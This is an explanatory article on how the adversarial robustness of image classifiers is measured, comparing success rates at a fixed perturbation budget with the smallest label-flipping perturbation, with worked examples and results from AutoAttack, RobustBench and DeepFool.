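# Measuring adversarial attacks by the smallest perturbation that flips a classifier

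## Perturbations, budgets and the distance to a changed label

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning classifier, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give a different label. Researchers use such attacks to measure how fragile a classifier is. They can limit the size of the change and count the inputs whose labels flip within that limit, or they can search for the smallest change that flips each input's label and record its size.

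A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every label and returning the label with the highest score. A greyscale image is represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space has 784 dimensions for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The classifier divides the space into regions, each with its own label, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that moves it across that boundary.

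The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations aimed at particular classifiers, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

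### Measuring the size of a change

Comparing the sizes of two perturbations requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the general formula for the family of norms in common use: ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). For example, in an image of two pixels, perturbation A might raise the first pixel by 0.3 and lower the second by 0.4, while perturbation B raises the first by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

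| Norm | What it measures | A = (0.3, −0.4) | B = (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Perturbations A and B are the same size under L2, but B is smaller under L0 and L1, and A is smaller under L∞. Attacks that minimise L0 therefore tend to alter a few pixels a lot, while attacks that minimise L∞ tend to alter nearly all of them a little. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't change the number of pixels it alters.

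Perturbation sizes in different norms are not directly comparable. For a perturbation of d numbers, the L2 size lies between the L∞ size and √d times the L∞ size. A common L∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers by that much has an L2 size of about 1.74. No norm is best for every task. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, think L∞ probably suits nearly black-and-white digits better, but they also build a toy problem with pictures of sports balls where L2 does better.

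### The minimum distance

With a norm chosen, the minimum distance of an input x is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that changes its label:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1.

Geometrically, this is the distance from x to the nearest part of the decision boundary that a valid image can reach. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses an infimum (a greatest lower bound) instead of the minimum, which makes no difference to any measurement. The minimum may not exist, because an input exactly on the boundary may keep its old label. In that case, perturbations that change the label can have sizes arbitrarily close to d(x), but none has exactly that size.

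The definition of a changed label does affect the numbers. The formula above compares the new label with the classifier's earlier answer, as Fawzi and colleagues do. Other work compares it with the true label. The two conventions differ only on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, where the true-label convention gives a distance of 0 because no change is necessary.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004 work by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) credits Lowd and Meek with asking whether an attacker can efficiently find an evasion whose cost is close to the minimum. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation of smallest L2 norm that makes a neural network assign a given target label to an image while keeping the pixels in range. They called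 the exact computation hard and used an approximation.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports the average size of label-changing perturbations for each of six MNIST classifiers. The averages range from 0.058 to 0.14, measured as root-mean-square change per pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying by √784 = 28 converts this range to L2 sizes of roughly 1.6 to 3.9.

In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues defined the robustness of a classifier as the mean of d(x) over the distribution of inputs. They distinguish it from the margin of a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier), which is the smallest distance over the training points. Bastani and colleagues later called d(x) pointwise robustness, and Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, call it adversarial distance. Where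 a norm makes little sense, a cost function can replace it. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) measures a Twitter-bot detector by the lowest-cost set of edits that lets an account evade it.

### A classifier simple enough to solve

For a linear classifier, algebra gives the minimum distance exactly. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and picks one of two labels by the sign of the total, w·x + b. Its boundary is flat, and for two pixels it is a line. To reach the boundary, a perturbation δ has to cancel the total, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b).

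How much can a perturbation of a given size move the total? Hölder's inequality sets the ceiling: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where q = p/(p − 1). Some perturbation always attains it, and so

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

The norm applied to w generally differs from the norm used to measure the perturbation. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) pairs an L2 perturbation with the L2 norm of w, and an L∞ perturbation with the L1 norm of w. By the same rule, an L1 perturbation pairs with the L∞ norm of w.

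If w = (3, 4), b = −3.8 and the image is x = (0.8, 0.6), the total w·x + b is 2.4 + 2.4 − 3.8 = 1.

| Perturbation norm | Norm of w | Minimum distance | Perturbation that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | L2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) |
| L∞ | L1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−0.143, −0.143) |
| L1 | L∞: 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, −0.25) |

Under L∞, every pixel may move by the full amount, so all the weights contribute. Under L1, the smallest perturbation puts the whole change on the pixel with the heaviest weight. L0 has no partner norm, but the minimum distance here is 1, since changing the second pixel alone flips the label. The formula does not include the pixel limits of 0 and 1. If the nearest boundary point falls outside them, the true minimum distance is larger than the formula gives.

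The same arithmetic shows why tiny changes per pixel can flip the label of a large image. Suppose a classifier has 784 weights of 0.1 each and its total for an image is 1. The L1 norm of w is 78.4, so lowering every pixel by about 0.013, roughly three grey levels out of 255, reaches the boundary. Random noise mostly cancels out in the sum. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be larger than the smallest label-changing perturbation by a factor of the order of √d to flip the label, where d is the input dimension.

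When there are more than two labels, each rival label has its own distance, and the smallest of these is the distance to a changed label. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, if the second-placed label trails the winner by 1 and their weights differ by a vector of L2 norm 2, its distance is 1/2, or 0.5. If the third-placed label trails by 2 and its weights differ from the winner's by a vector of L2 norm 8, its distance is 2/8, or 0.25, so the third-placed label is nearer.

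### What an attack finds

Neural networks have curved boundaries and no such formula, so an attack has to search. DeepFool, for instance, repeats the linear calculation on local approximations of the network. The size of any perturbation that flips the label is an upper bound on the minimum distance, because the minimum is taken over all such perturbations.

In the two-pixel example, an attack that moves only the first pixel has to lower it by 1/3 to change the label. Its attack distance is 0.333 in L2, while the minimum is 0.2. The difference of 0.133 is the excess distance. This is easy to compute for a linear classifier, but we usually can't compute it for a large neural network because we don't know the minimum.

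A lower bound on the smallest perturbation that flips the label requires a proof that no perturbation below some size works. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as sound but substantially harder to carry out than an attack. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because it may have failed due to a poor search rather than because the input is hard to flip.

### Success rate and robust accuracy by counting

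A budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size that a test allows. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort attacks into two families by how they treat it. A fixed-budget attack looks for the worst misclassification it can cause within ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification at all. The distances from the second kind yield the usual score for the first, because an input flips within the budget exactly when its distance is no larger than ε:

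success rate at ε = (number of inputs with distance ≤ ε) / (number of inputs).

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose distance to a misclassification is above ε. This uses the true-label convention, so inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have a distance of 0. Inputs for which the attack found no successful perturbation are assigned a distance of infinity.

Suppose ten inputs have these distances: 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.35. At a budget of 0.05, five flip, so the success rate and robust accuracy are both 50%. At 0.10, seven flip, and robust accuracy drops to 30%. At a budget of 0, only the input that was misclassified from the start counts, and robust accuracy equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 90%. An evaluator who leaves that input out of the success rate gets 4 out of 9 at 0.05, or 44%, and then success rate and robust accuracy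 no longer add up to 100%. Papers that report only one of the two need to state which convention they use.

Plotting robust accuracy against every budget gives the robustness curve, a staircase that steps down at each input's minimum distance. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, instead draw it as the share of inputs that fail within ε, which rises with ε and is the cumulative distribution of the minimum distances. We can compute robust accuracy at any budget from these distances, but we can't recover them from the accuracy at a single budget.

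The curve is exact for the inputs tested when it is built from true minimum distances. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this ideal curve from the empirical curve, which is built from the distances an attack finds. No attack distance is below the minimum, so the empirical curve never lies below the ideal one and can make a classifier look more robust than it is, but never less robust.

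### Comparing attacks and comparing models

The same distances can rank attacks or rank models, and the direction of "better" reverses between the two. On one model, with the same inputs and norm, the attack with smaller distances is the stronger. Under one attack, the model with larger distances is the more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues printed a table that serves for both. It gives the average L2 attack distance, divided by the L2 norm of the image, for DeepFool, for the fast gradient sign method (a single step along the sign of the gradient) and for the search by Szegedy and colleagues. Four of its rows:

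| Model | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |

DeepFool has the smallest number in every row, so it is the strongest of the three attacks on each of these models. Within each dataset, the columns show LeNet as the more robust model under all three attacks.

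Comparing attacks on one model is safer than comparing models under one attack. Each attack's distance is an upper bound on the model's unknown minimum, so the smaller of two distances is closer to it. The minimum differs between models, and the amount by which an attack overestimates it may differ too. On CIFAR-10, LeNet's distance exceeds that of Network in Network by about 30% when measured with DeepFool, 8% with the fast gradient sign method and more than 60% with the third attack.

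Sometimes even the ranking of networks by robustness depends on the attack used to measure it. Bastani and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on adversarial examples from the Szegedy search. The retrained network was more robust than the original when measured with that search, but not when measured with their own method, which finds closer adversarial examples.

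## The case for success rates at a fixed budget

The best argument for testing at a fixed budget starts from the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The budget ε usually defines what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that every defence needs a threat model, even when there is no real attacker in view, because otherwise no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works.

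One of their examples is a defence designed to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1.5. An attack has to succeed within that budget to break it, so knowing that an input flips at 4.5 doesn't help the attacker. For each input, it matters only whether the smallest perturbation that flips it is within 1.5.

Large perturbations can also change what an image shows. Carlini and colleagues point out that L∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that a perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image into solid grey. The mean smallest perturbation still counts distances this large. Suppose the smallest perturbation that flips model A is 0.01 on five images and 0.30 on five others, while for model B it is 0.05 on all ten. A's mean is 0.155, about three times B's, because of the five images at 0.30, which a person might no longer recognise after the perturbation. But an attacker with a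 budget of 8/255, about 0.031, flips half of A's images and none of B's.

A success rate also accounts easily for failed attacks. If an attack finds nothing within the budget, it counts as a failure and the input stays in the denominator. An average distance has no natural value for a failure, and leaving failures out can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose one attack flips nine inputs at a distance of 0.05 each and fails on the tenth, while another matches it on the nine and flips the tenth at 0.5. The second attack is better, but its average distance is 0.095, compared with 0.05 for the first.

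A shared budget also lets readers compare models from different papers, provided the papers use the same norm, test images and attack. Average distances would be comparable under those conditions too, so this advantage comes more from standardisation than from the budget. But the most widely used standard test has a fixed budget.

### The guidance of 2019

That standard did not exist when Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide, after new attacks had broken a series of published defences. They treated the success rate as a meaningful score for attacks that work within a limit on perturbation size. An attack without a limit can turn the image into a picture of something else, so it should always reach 100% and its success rate is uninformative. For these attacks, they advised evaluators to report the mean or median distortion, their word for perturbation size. Evaluators could also impose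 a limit afterwards and count any larger perturbation as a failure, provided that they stated the limit.

Some researchers thought a robustness curve more useful than any single number. A minimum-norm attack can produce the curve with almost no extra computation. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for every budget, although a binary search on each input reduces the work.

The curve also helps catch broken attacks. Success should never fall as the budget grows, and it should eventually reach 100%. If either condition fails, the attack is probably at fault. An evaluator who has tested only one budget can't check for either. So the guide supports reporting success rates for bounded attacks, but ideally as points on a curve.

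### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many inflated robustness claims on badly tuned or too similar attacks. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that the evaluator has nothing to tune:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It repeatedly steps in a direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back inside the budget, for 100 iterations.
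2. Auto-PGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, run once for each of nine target labels.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also run for nine target labels.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients, with 5,000 queries.

Auto-PGD begins with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stalled.

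The second loss avoids a weakness of the first. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero, leaving the search no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can produce that confidence without changing any label. The second loss divides the correct label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels the multiplication. In its basic form, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests had a robust accuracy of 89.48% against the first attack and 0% against the second.

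AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as flipped if any of them flips it. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 deterministic models from published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In the exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

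The results in the AutoAttack paper also give a practical reason to search directly within the budget. AutoAttack checks only whether the perturbation FAB finds fits within ε. On the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, targeted Auto-PGD reached a lower robust accuracy than FAB on 20, a higher one on four and the same on one. For most of the 20, the difference was around half a percentage point.

### RobustBench and its reference budgets

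*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to flip. The project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, includes a demonstration with 50 CIFAR-10 images and two Auto-PGD attacks. The network classified 46 images correctly. The first attack flipped 19 of them, and the second flipped one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of the 50 images correctly classified, a robust accuracy of 52%.

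The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and lists the lowest accuracy any attack has reached.

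Success rates at a fixed budget can make a model look more robust than it is, because a failed attack counts in the model's favour. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, since an attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't normally succeed where they fail.

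*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models in the four main rankings, with no CIFAR-10 entry later than 2024. The table combines these counts and mean AutoAttack results with the top scores that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

| Ranking | Budget | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Top robust accuracy |
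|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 59.68% |

Networks with ordinary training score 0% on CIFAR-10 under both norms and 0% on ImageNet. The L2 test on CIFAR-10 is the milder one, because a perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers changes each by only about two grey levels.

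The leader of the first ranking depends on which attacks are counted. Bunzel counts only AutoAttack and ranks a model called MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. Ecosyste.ms ranks it second, at 73.10%. Its tables appear to use the lowest accuracy from any attack, since they list one 2021 entry at 66.56%, the result of a stronger combination of attacks, rather than the 66.58% from AutoAttack alone. If so, another attack flipped MeanSparse's answers on about 2% of the test images, which it had classified correctly under AutoAttack, and this moved it out of first place. Ecosyste.ms instead ranks first a network that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

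First and second place on the leaderboard are 0.61 points apart, so small changes to the test matter. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and leaves out FAB as ineffective against its models. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's, so the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable even at the same budget.

### Where the budgets come from

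The threat-model argument is only as good as the reason for choosing a particular ε. Carlini and colleagues told evaluators to justify any bound they set. Croce and colleagues took their bounds from earlier work, in which researchers had chosen values at which the true label should stay the same.

The budgets roughly follow legibility. People can often still read an MNIST digit under L∞ noise of 0.3, the budget that Croce and Hein used for that dataset. CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at about 0.2, and the budget for them is less than a sixth of that. But the choice also depends heavily on convention. Croce and Hein had to list some CIFAR-10 models separately because their designers had used 0.031 instead of 8/255, a difference of a tenth of a grey level. RobustBench also matches its budgets to the ones that designers use in training, so many models are tested at the perturbation size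 used to train them.

A real attacker who can change a pixel by eight grey levels can also change it by nine, so a budget of eight has to stand for a different limit, either that the altered image still shows the same thing or that nobody notices the change. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study to test whether altered images still show the same thing. They ran AutoAttack at 8/255 against their best network and showed people the images that fooled it. They estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of adversarial images, and that human accuracy on AutoAttack images levels off near 90%. In one of their examples, people no longer agreed that a picture showed a horse.

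On that estimate, the leading network is about 16 points below human performance, rather than the 26 points implied by a target of 100%. The study is too small to establish the 10% figure precisely, but it counts against both justifications for 8/255. Perturbations of that size don't always preserve the label, and a change that alters people's answers is hard to call imperceptible.

Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments on ImageNet in which adversarial images fooled people more easily when the attack targeted a robust network. A budget that is harmless in tests of weak models may therefore produce more mislabelled images as models become more robust.

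These arguments support a limit on perturbation size rather than an average over all distances, because larger perturbations should change the true label more often. They give no reason to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. The choice matters because Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences changes with the limit, ε. In malware detection, a limit on size may be irrelevant because, as Carlini and colleagues note, the altered program only has to keep its harmful behaviour and escape detection.

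Carlini and colleagues concede that small-perturbation tests match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. The exact budget hardly matters when the goal is to expose such failures. An ordinary network with 0% accuracy at 8/255 is fragile even if the right budget was 6/255. But an evaluator needs a much better reason for the chosen budget when ranking two strong models whose scores differ by less than a percentage point.

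## The case for measuring the smallest perturbation

A test at a fixed budget records only whether the attack flipped each input, not how far the input was from flipping. Siedel and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary classifiers. One withstands every perturbation up to just below the budget on every test input, and the other has no robustness at all, yet both have a robust accuracy of 0%. If the budget is 8/255, the first might flip at 7.9/255 on every image and the second at 0.1/255. The mean smallest perturbation would then be 79 times larger for the first.

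The score also doesn't measure what happens above the budget. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, imagine two networks with similar robust accuracies. Many inputs to one network would flip if the perturbation were slightly larger than the budget, while inputs to the other could tolerate much more. They add that someone has to choose the budget before the test, perhaps without knowing what size of perturbation is acceptable. The score doesn't give a tolerance for individual inputs either, and this tolerance can depend heavily on the network. In their experiments, some inputs that flipped easily on one network needed a considerably larger perturbation on another.

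### Two models that both score about zero

Siedel and colleagues found a real case much like their hypothetical one. They measured distances on 500 CIFAR-10 images for two networks with the same architecture, Wide ResNet 28-4. The standard model was trained with random crops and flips of the training images. The augmented model's training also included blended images, other random transformations and random noise. Neither model was trained on adversarial examples. The researchers ran two attacks on each image and recorded the smaller distance, or 0 if the model already misclassified the image.

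| Measure | Standard model | Augmented model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at L∞ 8/255 | 0% | 1.4% | – |
| Mean L∞ distance | 0.0052 | 0.0102 | 2.0 |
| Mean L2 distance | 0.1459 | 0.3054 | 2.1 |
| Mean L1 distance | 3.6578 | 7.6676 | 2.1 |

The robust accuracies are almost the same, but the augmented model's mean distances are about twice as large under all three norms. The test allows an L∞ perturbation of 8/255, or 8 grey levels, while labels flip at 1.3 grey levels on average for the standard model and 2.6 for the augmented model, so nearly every image flips on both. On a sample of 500 images, 1.4% is only seven images, whereas every image contributes to the mean distances.

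These distances come from attacks, so part of the doubling could be due to the attacks working less well on the augmented model. The similar ratios make this less likely, because the researchers paired their own attack with a different second attack for each norm. They also consider the result plausible because earlier research had linked this kind of random augmentation to better adversarial robustness.

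A smaller budget might also have separated the models. A budget of 2/255, or 0.0078, lies between the standard model's mean distance and the augmented model's. But an evaluator would need some idea of the distances to know that 2/255 is a good choice. *CÆNL* (2026), a study of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the training examples to label, had this problem. In several of its experiments, the trained networks classified at most one of 5,000 attacked images correctly. A pilot experiment had also ended with zero robust accuracy at 8/255. The researchers then tried smaller budgets and found no overall advantage over choosing the examples at random. Measuring distances would have spared them the search for a usable budget, though it might not have revealed an advantage either.

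Recent results for published defences show even larger hidden differences. Scionis and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 defences that all have 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 under both AutoAttack and their own set of minimum-norm attacks. They also scored each defence by the area under its robustness curve, which equals its mean attack distance. The three scored 1.3, 10.3 and 13.5 on a scale where 100 stands for the best distance any tested model achieved on each image, so the highest mean distance is about ten times the lowest.

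### When a small change of budget changes the leader

A single budget can also mislead when the scores are far from zero. Schott, Rauber and colleagues reported an early case in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), where they compared their own classifier, Binary ABS, with a network by Madry and colleagues, then the leading defence. Binary ABS rounds every pixel to black or white, fits a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image. They ran many attacks and kept the smallest distance for each image. The table gives their L∞ results for these two models and two simpler networks.

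| Model | Median distance | Accuracy at a budget of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 0% |
| Ordinary network with rounded pixels | 0.34 | 64% |
| Madry and colleagues' network | 0.34 | 88% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 77% |

At a perturbation size of 0.3, Madry and colleagues' network leads Binary ABS by 11 points in accuracy. But the network's median distance is 0.34, so its accuracy has dropped to about 50% at that size. Binary ABS doesn't fall to 50% until 0.44. Schott and colleagues conclude that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. They attribute the other network's lead to the choice of 0.3, the size its designers had optimised it for.

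The drop in accuracy for Madry and colleagues' network is certain for the images tested, because the attacks found perturbations that flip its labels. The distances measured for Binary ABS are less certain and may be too large. Its design prevents attacks from computing gradients directly, and Schott and colleagues concede that this may give it an unfair advantage, although they built a special attack to compensate. A stronger attack could shrink or remove its lead at 0.35.

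In the table, the network with rounded pixels has the same median distance as Madry and colleagues' network, but its accuracy at 0.3 is 24 points lower. The median is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, so, like accuracy at a fixed budget, it describes a single point on the robustness curve. The strongest case for measuring distances therefore depends on keeping all of them, rather than replacing one summary number with another.

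### Comparing attacks that all succeed

Two attacks can also have the same success rate when one finds much smaller perturbations than the other. For example, if the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label has an L∞ size of 0.005, one attack might flip the label at 0.006 and another at 0.030. Both count as successes at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), even though the second perturbation is five times as large. If the same happens on every image, both attacks score 100%, and only the sizes of their perturbations distinguish them.

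*AttackBench* gives each attack an optimality score, based on how close its robustness curve comes to the curve built from the smallest distances found by any attack in the test. An attack that finds consistently smaller distances therefore scores higher than another, even when both flip every image within 8/255. Cinà and colleagues designed the benchmark to avoid judging attacks at a single budget. They argue that neither a success rate nor a median distance shows how close an attack comes to the best possible result.

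A saturated success rate reflects the budget more than the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that an attack may do well at one budget and poorly at another. A smaller budget would separate some of the attacks that all reach 100%, but the best value would differ from model to model. The budget may have to be several times smaller for an ordinary network than for a robust one before any attack fails.

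However, smaller distances do not always make an attack more useful at a given budget. For example, an attack might flip nine images at a distance of 0.010 and a tenth at 0.033. Halving the nine small distances would lower the mean by 0.0045 but flip no additional image within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Reducing only the largest distance to 0.030 would lower the mean by just 0.0003 but raise the success rate from 90% to 100%. The second improvement matters more for testing a defence at that budget, though mean distance is the better guide to how closely an attack approaches the decision boundary.

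### Where distances help less

Siedel and colleagues conclude that their measure is useful "at least for comparing models with about similar adversarial accuracy", by which they mean robust accuracy. Their third model shows why this limit is sensible. It had a similar architecture but was adversarially trained, or trained on attacked images, and its mean L2 distance was 1.7779, about 12 times the standard model's and six times the augmented model's.

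A success rate would probably have revealed that difference too. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, more than three times the standard model's mean distance and less than a third of the adversarially trained model's, so most of the standard model's images should flip within the budget, while many of the adversarially trained model's should not. Here an evaluator needs the distances only to measure how large the gap is.

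The distances for the adversarially trained model are also less reliable because the attacks failed on 20 of the 500 images (4%). Siedel and colleagues gave each of these the largest distance found on any other image, so the mean depends partly on that convention. If the largest distance was 5, the 20 images would account for 0.2 of the mean of 1.7779. Schott and colleagues avoided this problem by using medians. They counted a failed attack as an infinite distance, which leaves the median finite as long as the attacks succeed on more than half of the images.

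Another difficulty is that large perturbations may change what an image shows. This hardly affects the comparison of the standard and augmented models, whose labels nearly always flip at sizes below 8/255. But the adversarially trained model's mean distance is about as large in L2 as a change of eight grey levels to every number in the image, and some of its individual distances must be larger. The more robust the models are, the more their average distances depend on perturbations that may have changed the correct answer.

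### Answering the threat-model argument

A supporter of fixed budgets could accept these measurements and still argue that the doubled distances are irrelevant. An attacker who may change each pixel by 8/255 can flip almost every image on both the standard and the augmented model. A system built on either model would be insecure, and the augmented model's extra tolerance of about one grey level would not protect anyone.

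Supporters of distances reply that the conclusion holds only for that attacker, and that researchers did not choose 8/255 by studying attackers. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that earlier work gives no rigorous justification for the common L∞ budget of 0.03, and suggests that researchers chose such values purely by experience. Preserving the true label would justify other values just as well. An attacker limited to two grey levels would probably find the augmented model noticeably harder to fool than the standard one.

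Carlini and colleagues list two reasons to measure robustness that don't involve an attacker. The first is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case when its environment is unpredictable. Random testing is poor at finding the worst case, since a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a billion. The second is to track how far machine learning remains from human abilities. Neither purpose has a natural perturbation budget, and Carlini and colleagues give the average or median minimum distance as a common definition of robustness.

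Researchers can make claims about minimum distances that an experiment could refute. If they state that a model's mean minimum distance under L∞ is at least 0.01 on a given set of images, anyone can refute the claim with an attack that achieves a smaller mean.

Supporters can also point out that a published list of distances lets readers calculate both the median distance and the success rate at any budget they choose. This would help with a problem that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues describe: some papers report success rates at a fixed budget and others report median distances, so readers can't compare their results.

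These success rates are only as accurate as the distances the attack finds. In Croce and Hein's tests, the minimum-norm attack FAB usually flipped slightly fewer images at 8/255 than an attack designed for that budget. Newer minimum-norm attacks have narrowed the gap. Scionis and colleagues combined several of them and tested the combination on 13 models they had not used to choose it. At the standard L∞ budgets, the resulting robust accuracies were on average only 0.2 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. Under L2, they were 1.5 points lower, so the minimum-norm attacks were the stronger test there even at a fixed budget.

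## How attacks search for the smallest perturbation

Computing the minimum distance exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast on every network. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes attacks as heuristics for this problem. A good attack moves the image across the decision boundary while keeping the perturbation small, but these goals conflict because a larger perturbation is more likely to flip the label.

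The main attacks all use gradients. The gradient of a score f at an image x, written ∇f(x), lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes.

### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the flat boundary that this implies, and repeats from there. With two labels and a score f whose sign decides between them, each step is

x ← x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

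For a linear classifier, the gradient is just the list of weights, and one step reaches the boundary. Take the earlier example with w = (3, 4), b = −3.8 and the image (0.8, 0.6), where f(x) = 1:

1. The gradient is (3, 4), and its squared length is 25.
2. The step is −(1/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.12, −0.16).
3. The new image is (0.68, 0.44), where the score is 2.04 + 1.76 − 3.8 = 0, exactly on the boundary.
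4. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 gives (−0.1224, −0.1632) and a score of −0.02, so the label flips.

The attack distance is 0.204, which is 2% more than the minimum of 0.2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added this overshoot because the search often converges to a point on the boundary without crossing it.

A curved boundary causes a larger error. Suppose the score is x₂ − x₁² and the image is (0.2, 0.8), which has a score of 0.76 and a gradient of (−0.4, 1). DeepFool's first step lands at about (0.46, 0.14), where the score is already negative, so it stops. The step is 0.706 long, even before the overshoot is added. The nearest boundary point, at about (0.67, 0.45), is 0.587 from the image, so DeepFool overestimates the minimum by 20%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation.

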